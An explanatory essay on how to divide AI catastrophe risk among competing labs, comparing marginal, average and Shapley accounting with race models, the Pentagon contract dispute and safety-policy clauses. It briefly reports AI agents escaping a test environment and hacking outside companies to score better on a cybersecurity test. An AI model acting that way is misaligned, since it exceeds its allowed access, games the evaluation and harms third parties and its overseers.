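# Apportioning responsibility for AI risk among competing AI developers

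## AI races, shared risk and what a share of it could mean

A few companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Several of their leaders say openly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, for instance if humans lose control of AI systems or use them to make biological weapons. The probability of a catastrophe depends on what all of the companies do, so it is not obvious how much of the risk to attribute to each one.

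There are three main ways to calculate a company's share of the risk. Marginal accounting compares the current risk with the risk if that company were absent. Average accounting divides the total risk among the companies, equally or in proportion to something like their spending on computing. Shapley accounting, which goes back to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on dividing the gains of cooperation, averages the risk a company adds over every possible order in which the companies could enter the race. The three methods can give very different results for the same company, especially one that joined the race on the grounds that it would be more careful than those already in it.

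### Who is racing

People in the field call these companies labs. Berkowitz (2026) counts four big ones in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, formerly called xAI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also covers Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

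The ranking of the leading AI developers changes quickly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. By early December, Pejic (2026) was arguing in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that OpenAI was no longer a front-runner, because it would struggle to raise money without accepting a lower valuation than before. That is one commentator's view, and OpenAI's models remain among the strongest. Still, any share that depends on who is ahead or biggest could go out of date within months.

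### Why the labs share the risk

The harm from a major AI disaster would not stay with the lab that caused it or with its customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, notes that such a disaster could hit a large part of society that never dealt with the company. A small example came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A true catastrophe would affect everyone, including rival labs, and a lab's precautions with its own models would not protect it from another lab's models.

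The labs also change one another's behaviour. Askell and colleagues describe the mechanism, which they call a race to the bottom. Suppose that being first pays more than being second. One company spends less on safety testing and moves faster. Its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut their own testing to catch up. Once they all have, the companies stand roughly where they stood before, only now with riskier systems. Each would have preferred the outcome in which nobody cut, and none could get there alone. (Formal race models work out when this happens and how far it goes.)

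The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage and outside constraints are weak. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers do better in many markets, and they present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. Drug companies also race, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulators, courts and customers make safety failures expensive for them.

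Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class race dynamics as a "risk amplifier" that makes every other kind of AI risk more likely but is not a separate kind of failure. This complicates any attempt to divide the risk, because a lab can add to the danger by making another lab hurry, even if its own models never hurt anyone. An accounting method has to specify whether that added risk belongs to the lab that applied the pressure or the one that gave in to it, and methods differ on this.

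In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international tools for slowing the automation of AI research. They wrote that each company faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In September the heads of the four big labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, by Berkowitz's count. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks their competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. This testimony calls for some caution, because a company caught in a race would say it would stop if the others did, and so would a company with no wish to stop.

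Competitive pressure can also improve safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "race to the top", in which one lab shows that a careful company can succeed commercially and rivals then have to compete on safety as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that this was the company's purpose from the start, but argues that it is no longer enough and that the labs must also slow down.

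The evidence that competition can make AI developers safer is mixed. After a run of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems, Fortune (2026) reported that two of the leading companies had paused training and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow so much that they lost customers. But in July the Future of Life Institute found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. Anthropic ranked first in its assessment, with a C+.

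### Causal share, blame and duty

"Responsible" can mean several things here, as an ordinary case shows. Three flats share one drain. The family on the top floor pours in most of the cooking fat, but they moved in a month ago and nobody has warned them. The tenant on the middle floor pours in only a little, but is a plumber and knows what fat does to a shared pipe. The tenant on the ground floor pours in none, but has the only key to the cellar where the water shuts off. One evening the drain blocks and water starts running into the shop next door.

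The family has the largest causal share: they contributed most to the flood. The blame falls mainly on the plumber, who contributed less and knew better. And the person who must do something this minute is the one with the key, who caused nothing and did nothing wrong. (The family acquires a duty too, once somebody explains about the fat.)

The same distinction applies to labs. A lab's causal share is how much it contributes to the risk. Its blame is how much one can fault it, given what it knew and what else it could have done. Its duty is what it must do now. Suppose one person calls a lab responsible because it trains dangerous models, and another denies this because the lab is more careful than its rivals. They may not disagree, because the first is talking about causal share and the second about blame.

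Marginal, average and Shapley accounting all appear to measure causal share. Inferring blame or duty from causal share takes further premises, and much of the dispute about AI companies is over those premises.

### What people want a share for

One use of a lab's share of AI risk is to judge whether the lab should exist at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls this as a "haunting question" from before Anthropic's founding. Amodei's answer is that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, unlike the odds of a die, which are fixed. If so, a lab could justify its existence by building better than others would, or by getting them to build better. A critic can accept this premise and still question whether Anthropic has done either.

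An existing lab has to decide what to do next, such as whether to train a larger model or hold one back. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the dilemma as a choice between slowing down and perhaps falling behind, or pressing ahead and perhaps losing control. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei holds that American labs can slow only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. The decision therefore depends heavily on how rivals would respond, and a lab could be unsure of their response even if it knew its exact share of today's risk.

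Others want to assign blame. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks worse, but observes that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is winning the race. This is a criticism only if leading the race adds to a company's responsibility. Anthropic's defenders would answer that some company was going to lead, and that it is better for the leader to be one that has tried to put caution ahead of speed, as Amodei claims Anthropic has. How far this excuses Anthropic depends on how one treats a contribution to risk that rivals would have made anyway.

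Shares of risk could also determine how much each company pays. Courts usually award damages after harm has happened, but Askell and colleagues give reasons why that may not work for AI. The harm may be too diffuse to attribute to a single company, or too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Because a company cannot lose more than it owns, it also has reason to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. A government could instead charge in advance, through a levy or compulsory insurance, but it would then need a rule for dividing the risk among companies before any harm occurs. Of the possible uses, this one most clearly needs numerical shares that add up to the total charge.

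### How 272 experts assigned responsibility

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of experts about responsibility for AI risks. They used a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which participants can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The study began in September 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The survey listed 24 AI risks, and each expert rated only those within their expertise.

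One of the 24 risks was the race, listed as "competitive dynamics". On average, the panel estimated a 16.6% chance that it would lead to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were, and about 7% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. "Catastrophe" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than human extinction. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in a risk often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than experienced forecasters do.

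The experts scored seven kinds of actor on responsibility, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI, the category that includes the racing labs, received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received a median of 4 or 5 on most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the panel judged them and users to be the most vulnerable.

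These scores mostly measure duty. Saeri and colleagues asked who was responsible *for addressing* each risk, and they defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation (who should lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). Because causal influence is only one of three components and blame is not included, a party with the means to address a risk might well score as high as the party that caused it. They acknowledge as a limitation that they did not separate who could act, who should act, and whose action would be pivotal. They also think the experts' disagreements about responsibility were largely normative, which means that more data would not resolve them.

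The scores also aren't shares of responsibility, since developers and governments can both receive a 5 and the scores don't have to add up to a total. The study treats all general-purpose developers as a single category, so it doesn't show how Anthropic's responsibility compares with OpenAI's or Google's. This gap matters because Saeri and colleagues worry that when responsibility is spread over many actors, nobody may end up holding it.

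### An example with three labs

Dividing a risk among labs requires knowing, or assuming, what the risk would be without some of them. For each possible group of labs, a risk table gives the chance of catastrophe if only those labs were developing advanced AI. This chance is usually written v(S), where S is the group. In the table below, A and B are ordinary labs and C is a safety-focused one. All the figures are invented.

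| Labs developing (S) | Chance of catastrophe, v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A | 24% |
| B | 24% |
| C | 12% |
| A and B | 30% |
| A and C | 24% |
| B and C | 24% |
| A, B and C | 27% |

A and B are interchangeable, and either one alone is fairly dangerous. Together they are more dangerous than one, but far less than twice as dangerous. They might, for example, pursue the same advances and run many of the same risks, with some extra danger because each pushes the other to move faster.

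C is more careful, but if it were the only lab in the world there would still be a 12% chance of catastrophe, compared with none in a world without labs. When C joins A, the total stays at 24% because A takes just enough extra care to cancel the risk C adds. When C joins A and B, the total falls from 30% to 27%, roughly as in the race to the top, because A and B take enough extra care to more than offset the risk C adds.

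The table counts only A, B and C, and treats everyone else, from governments to chip makers, as part of the surroundings. The zero in the first row means that if these three did not exist, nobody else would build the technology and cause the catastrophe in their place. That is hard to believe of any three real labs while others, in China and elsewhere, are also developing AI. No one can observe most of the rows either, because all of the labs do exist, so the values in those rows are conjecture.

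The most debatable assumption is that C makes A and B race less. Someone who thinks a third well-funded competitor mainly makes them race faster would put a figure above 30% in the last row of the table.

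## Marginal accounting: what changes if one lab is absent

Marginal accounting gives each lab a single number, its marginal contribution. In the notation of the risk table:

marginal contribution of a lab = v(all labs) − v(all labs except that one)

In the three-lab example, the chance of catastrophe is 27% when A, B and C are all developing. Without A it would be 24%, so A's marginal contribution is 3 percentage points. B's is the same because A and B are interchangeable. Without C the chance would be 30%, so C's marginal contribution is −3 points. By this measure C makes the world slightly safer, even though it would create a 12% chance of catastrophe if it were the only lab.

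### Why the contributions don't add up to the total

The three contributions sum to 3 points, but the total risk is 27. The other 24 points belong to nobody.

Removing the labs one at a time shows which part of the risk marginal accounting leaves out. Removing A lowers the risk from 27% to 24%, removing B as well lowers it to 12%, and removing C brings it to zero. These drops of 3, 12 and 12 points add up to 27. But marginal accounting measures the effect of removing each lab while the other two are still in place, so it counts only 3 points for B, even though removing B lowers the risk by 12 points once A is gone.

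This happens because A and B largely duplicate each other's danger. If their 24% risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%, and each would add 18 points to the other's 24. In the table, the two together reach only 30% when C is absent, so each adds 6. If they were perfect duplicates, the pair would be as dangerous as either one alone, so each would have a marginal contribution of zero even though the chance of catastrophe was 24%. This is overdetermination, in which more contributors are present than the outcome needs, so no single one makes a difference.

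The labs' marginal contributions can also add up to more than the total risk. Suppose two labs would each be harmless alone, but racing each other creates a 10% chance of catastrophe. Removing either lab would eliminate the whole risk, so each has a marginal contribution of 10 percentage points, and these contributions add up to 20.

For some purposes this doesn't matter. A person deciding whether to found C wants to know what founding it would change, and doesn't need the numbers to sum to 27. But it matters a great deal for a levy. A government that charged the labs in the example by marginal contribution would bill A and B for 3 points each and pay C for 3, so no lab would be charged for most of the danger.

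### What "absent" means

The formula measures a lab's effect against a baseline, a world without the lab, and there are several possible baselines.

One counterfactual is a world in which the lab never existed. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start it, so some of them might otherwise have stayed. Its investors might have backed a rival or invested outside AI. Rivals also could not have copied its safety practices or rushed releases to keep up with it. Guesses about this world become less reliable the earlier it diverges from the actual one.

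Closing the lab today would be different, because rivals would keep whatever they had learned from it and its published research would still be available. Its existing models might also remain dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a mathematical model of two competing firms, assumes that AI more advanced than safety research can handle stays dangerous until safety research catches up, even if its developer pauses. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model by the same two economists, assumes instead that only pushing the technology further is dangerous, and that a firm can safely go on using what it has already built. Whether a lab could end its contribution to the risk by stopping depends on which assumption is closer to the truth.

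A lab could also stay in business but skip one release. Some of its customers would use a rival's model for a few months, while the lab might well keep training its next one. The effect on risk would probably be small, and could be an increase or a decrease.

The same lab can have a positive contribution on one baseline and a negative one on another. Its founding might have sped up the race, while its departure now might remove the competitor that pushes the others hardest on safety. A critic who says Anthropic made things worse and a defender who says that closing it would make things worse could both be right. The table's figures fit the first baseline best, since its top row describes a world in which none of the three labs exists. For a departure today, the 30% in the row for A and B could be too high, if A and B kept the caution they had learned from C, or too low, if they also hired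 C's staff and bought its chips. (Companies whose safety policies mention competitors use yet another baseline, the risk that rivals' models already pose.)

### Taking replaceability apart

Most arguments about whether a lab makes a difference concern replaceability, which is how far rivals would do what the lab does if it were absent. A simple subtraction separates the parts:

net effect = risk the lab's own work adds − risk rivals would add by filling its place

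Take a lab whose own work adds 10 points of risk. Its net effect depends entirely on how much rivals would fill.

| Risk from the lab's own work | Risk rivals would add in its absence | Net effect of the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 points | +10 |
| 10 points | 8 points | +2 |
| 10 points | 12 points | −2 |

If nobody would fill the gap, the lab is responsible for a real increase of 10 points. If rivals would do most of the same work in the same way, the lab makes little difference. And if they would do the work less carefully, the lab lowers the risk, even though its own work is dangerous. Defenders of a safety-focused lab usually have the bottom row in mind. A critic can agree with them that the lab's own work adds 10 points and still think rivals would fill only 2 or 3 of them. (Whether a lab in the lower rows is free of blame is a separate question, for the section on replaceable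 labs.)

Overlap and replacement could both explain why A, which alone would create a 24% chance of catastrophe, has a marginal contribution of only 3 points. Overlap means B would cause the same catastrophe without changing anything it does, while replacement means B would expand if A disappeared. The table gives only the end result, so it can't be used to tell them apart. That would take evidence about how AI systems fail, for overlap, and about how companies behave, for replacement.

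Several things decide how much rivals fill.

Chips are probably the easiest input to replace in the short run. If factories are already selling everything they make, another buyer will take the chips the absent lab would have bought. Over several years this is less certain, because lower demand would mean fewer new factories.

The effect on funding is harder to judge. An investor who wanted to own part of an AI company would probably have bought part of another one, but someone convinced by one founder's plan might not have invested in AI at all. Similarly, some researchers would work at whichever lab offered the most computing power, while others joined a safety-focused lab because they weren't willing to work at the alternatives. If the second group is large, a safety-focused lab has brought people into the race who would otherwise have stayed out, and its rivals could only partly replace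 it.

If a lab is absent, its customers can quickly take their spending to other labs, but that revenue replaces only the absent lab's scale. The resulting risk also depends on how careful the new supplier is and on whether the remaining labs slow down or speed up with one fewer competitor.

### The Pentagon contract: a replacement within hours

In February 2026 the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, told Anthropic that it would deal only with AI companies that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its exclusions for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company on the government's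 classified networks and that it would help move the work to another supplier if the department dropped Anthropic.

The department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks hours later. By May, eight companies had agreements covering "lawful operational use" on those networks, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. They included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

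So the department found a willing supplier almost at once, but moving the work took much longer. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a migration still under way in September, more than six months after the break. A lab that withdraws may therefore have a real effect during the delay, even if rivals eventually take over all its work.

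It is less clear whether another lab allowed the two uses Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists both among the company's own red lines and adds a third, high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were because it runs the models only in the cloud, under its own safety systems, with its own security-cleared staff involved. If OpenAI is right, the department replaced Claude for ordinary work such as intelligence analysis and planning but did not gain the two disputed uses.

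Axios noted that critics think the deal leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its limit on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, even if they later change. Amodei had pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a promise to obey the law doesn't rule out mass surveillance. Four days later, on 2 March, OpenAI announced added wording that forbids deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data.

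OpenAI credits the new wording to its talks with the department. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic's public objection may also have helped. If it did, the refusal changed the terms on which a rival replaced Anthropic, and the replacement carried less risk than it would have after a quiet withdrawal. Looking only at how fast OpenAI stepped in would miss this possible effect.

The case is limited as evidence because Anthropic refused particular uses but kept competing. The department was also unusually determined to replace it, and defended the supply-chain label in court. Anthropic lost its challenge to the label in September, as Croxton (2026) reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal, so the company may have gained customers in one market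 while losing a large one in another.

### Gan's model: more labs, faster labs

Economists use models to study whether the remaining labs would speed up or slow down if one were gone, because this is much harder to observe than a contract moving from one company to another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a chance of catastrophe for races with different numbers of labs, which marginal accounting requires.

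Gan models a group of identical labs through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do the job of a machine-learning engineer and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a fixed share for making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that goes faster reaches each dangerous level of capability knowing less about how to control it. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future profits of all of them. Otherwise, every lab keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a large commercial prize, which a lab has a better chance of winning if it finishes earlier.

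Two forces, which Gan calls the contest and the hazard externality, make the labs go faster than they would if they decided together. The contest is each lab's incentive to win the prize. In the main version of the model, a lab with a one-year lead has 2.5 times the odds of winning that a rival has. Any gain one lab makes this way is a loss to the others, so the labs as a group gain nothing from hurrying for the prize. The hazard externality arises because a lab that speeds up endangers every lab's profits but considers only the danger to its own. With three labs, it in effect counts a third of the harm.

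Gan measures these forces by how much a lab would demand in exchange for one more month of delay, expressed as a reduction in the cumulative hazard. (For small risks, cumulative hazard is about the same as the probability of catastrophe.) The demand is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of the contest and π the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs this comes to about 8.3 percentage points:

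- 0.25 for ordinary discounting, because later profits are worth less
- 0.5 because each lab ignores the losses of the other two
- 7.5 because of the contest

If a common rule set one research share for all labs to maximize their joint profits, they would accept the same month for a cut of 0.25. Adding a lab increases the cut that competing labs demand, because each lab then ignores the losses of one more company and has one more rival it could take the prize from.

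| Who is developing | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan doesn't calculate marginal contributions, but they follow by subtraction. Going from two labs to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, so the third lab's marginal contribution is 22 percentage points. Since the labs are identical, removing any one of the three would lower the risk by the same amount, and their contributions add up to 66 points out of 75. With four labs, each contributes 6 points, for a total of 24 out of 81. With five, the risk is still 81%, but each lab contributes nothing because the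 other four would already race at the maximum speed.

These figures need a good deal of caution, and Gan describes them as a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The other rows follow from those choices. In Gan's milder version, where three racing labs face a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers that chance to about 4%.

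The result that more labs mean more risk also depends on an assumption about where danger comes from. In the main version, Gan divides a fixed amount of risk among however many labs there are, so adding a lab adds no danger if everyone's speed stays the same. If a lab is absent, the remaining labs take over all of its own risk at any given speed. The third lab's 22 points come entirely from the race going faster, since all three spend 50% on capability research when two would have spent 11%. A lab could therefore be completely replaceable as a source of dangerous models and still add a great deal of risk by pushing the others to go faster.

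Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each lab brings its own fixed amount of danger. Total risk still rises with each lab added, from one to five. The labs can slow down as more join, but the total rises anyway because there are more sources of danger. Gan presents this as a numerical result for the cases tested, not as a general law.

#### When one lab holds back

Gan also models a case where one of the three labs holds back rather than being absent, and the other two respond as they like. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the share the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves when it binds all three. If one lab instead promises to spend no more than 10% on capability research, the risk falls only to 68%, against 52% if all three kept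 to that limit.

Gan's formula for total risk splits the 18-point drop into the parts of the replaceability equation. If the rivals had carried on at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 61%. So roughly 14 points come from the lab's own restraint, and 4 more come from the rivals slowing down. Here the lab's net effect is larger than the effect of its own restraint, because the rivals slow down instead of filling the gap.

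This goes against the common argument that a lab that slows down gives up its place to someone less careful. But when one lab slows down slightly, Gan finds that rivals also slow down only if the prize for leading is large compared with the business every lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is smaller. In the main version of the model, the prize is exactly the size at which rivals do neither, so they slow down only because the restraint is drastic. Someone who thinks the prize for leading in AI is modest should expect rivals to fill at least some of the gap.

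The choice of baseline also matters. Removing the third lab lowers the risk by 22 points, while keeping it in the race at almost zero research lowers it by 18. This is partly because each lab in a two-lab race takes into account half of the danger it creates, whereas the two rivals of a restrained lab still take into account only a third.

### Does an extra competitor always add risk?

The idea that more competitors make an AI race more dangerous is older than the race among today's labs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how careful to be, and the team with the highest skill minus carefulness wins. Only the winner's AI matters, and the less careful the winner was, the more likely a disaster is.

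In the simplest version, no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that becomes slightly less careful is more likely to win, which matters more to it the more it would hate to see another team win. But it also makes disaster slightly more likely if it was going to win anyway. Armstrong and colleagues find that these two effects balance when the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Here n is the number of teams, and e is enmity, which ranges from 0 if teams don't mind who wins to 1 if a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The top of the range of skill is μ, so a low μ means that taking fewer precautions matters a lot compared with skill. When μ is at least en, teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

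When μ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 75% with four. Each team's marginal contribution in a race of n teams is μ/(en(n − 1)), which here is 17 percentage points with three teams and 8 with four. As in Gan's model, this contribution shrinks as more teams join the race, while the total risk rises.

However, adding a team can lower the risk when each team knows its own skill but not the others'. In that case, only the less skilled teams cut corners, since they have little chance of winning otherwise. If skill matters enough, adding teams makes it less likely that one of these teams wins, and the risk falls. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, for example, the formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five. An extra team can thus have a negative marginal contribution without being more careful than the rest. Armstrong and colleagues still concluded that fewer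 teams are safer in most situations, and suggested encouraging groups to merge.

Economists writing in 2026 mostly agree that more competing labs mean more risk, but they disagree about the mechanism. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) treat the industry's resources as a fixed pool, which firms divide between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks as well as people can.) When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed. If one lab were absent, its rivals would take over all its money and chips. Gan instead assumes that each lab brings its own computing power and takes it away when it leaves. Because the result holds under both assumptions, it is somewhat sturdier than it would be from one model alone.

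Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This is the replaceability argument as each company would apply it to itself. If enough companies reason this way, they create the race that each treats as a given.

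In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh compare two competing firms with a single one. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, two firms always push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but never beyond a limit that depends on the danger and the profits. A second firm therefore can't reduce the risk in this model. The model also can't represent a lab like C, because the two firms have the same payoffs and neither cares more about safety.

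In their later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, neither firm gains by racing if the other holds back, and the only stable outcome is for both to hold back. In between, both racing and both holding back can be stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. Two people could therefore agree about the technology, the profits and the danger but disagree about how much risk a particular lab adds, because they expect its rivals to behave differently.

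There is little direct evidence on how competitors respond to the number of rivals. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play a simplified race game in which players repeatedly chose between slow, safe development and fast, risky development. In games with three, four and five players, risky play did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some players could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game. Pham and colleagues call the findings exploratory, and AI models playing a game for points are a weak guide to what companies would do with billions of dollars at stake.

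None of these models gives much direct support to the assumption that C makes A and B more careful. The closest is a result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that a cautious new entrant can improve the outcome in some circumstances. Their entrant is a publicly funded project designed to put safety ahead of speed, and private firms respond by slowing down. They also find that a private firm could have the same effect if it could credibly commit to caution. A safety-focused company that has to keep up with competitors to attract investors would find it harder than a government project to make that commitment.

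## Marginal-risk clauses in AI companies' safety policies

AI companies already use marginal risk to decide how cautious to be with their own models. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework, a largely voluntary policy that lists the dangerous abilities a company tests for and the protections it will adopt if it finds them. The frameworks use two measures of risk, a model's absolute risk, which is all the risk it poses, and its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline.

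The choice of baseline can decide the answer. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, give four examples: what people can do unaided, the state of the world at some past date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. For the past-date baseline they cite a workshop paper by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*

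OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, uses a past date as a baseline. One of its tests is whether a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. If a model raises the chance of an attack by 2 percentage points against that baseline, it will still do so after a rival releases an equally helpful model. Measured against the rival's model, the same model's contribution would fall to roughly zero.

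Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure but object to using competitors as the baseline. Other industries rarely do this. An aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest precedent they find is in biosecurity, where people sometimes argue that one more laboratory working on a virus adds little risk if several already have it. Those laboratories, however, are strictly regulated.

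### Anthropic's exception, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarized this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This commitment limits absolute risk, so it does not depend on what rivals do.

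But Anthropic's policy always had an exception. In the 2023 version it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, if AI could help prevent it. Anthropic might then loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much broader. It now applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, even if that developer was not a bad actor and catastrophe was not imminent. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US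 government to regulate. This wording was still in force in 2025.

The 2024 clause applies marginal accounting only to the decision whether to relax Anthropic's safeguards. Its baseline is a world in which the rival's poorly protected model exists and Anthropic keeps its safeguards. Anthropic made the large assumption that the rival's conduct would make the increase in risk small, and it did not promise to check.

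### Version 3: company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, mainly because of a collective-action problem in which no company gains by holding back alone. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

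When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it also described practical problems with the old one. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous either. Longer laboratory trials ended only after more powerful models had come out. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND, a research organisation, considers its highest standard for protecting AI models from theft "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will need help from national security agencies.

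Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On chemical and biological weapons, for example, it will keep at least its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous requests and controls against theft. It recommends that all developers adopt security against much better-resourced attackers, but won't commit to doing so alone.

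According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started from strong future safeguards that the company could relax if competitors were lax. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, but it removed the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

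#### What Anthropic must disclose

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still in force in mid-November. In it, "marginal risk analysis" means arguing that Anthropic's own systems pose comparatively little risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

The marginal risk a lab reports depends on how it interprets "unavoidably". In the three-lab example, A and B could each treat the other's risk as unavoidable and report a marginal contribution of only 3 points, although the total would be 15 points lower if both were absent. A can't prevent B's risk by acting alone, but a government that can regulate both labs could, as could the two labs together if they can make an agreement.

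Anthropic has attached several conditions to the use of this argument. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models, and there it must admit when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited. If Anthropic judges that systems like its own impose a high risk industry-wide, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk analysis, it must also explain:

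- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment
- what benefits, if any, it expects from keeping its models in use or making more capable ones
- what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation.

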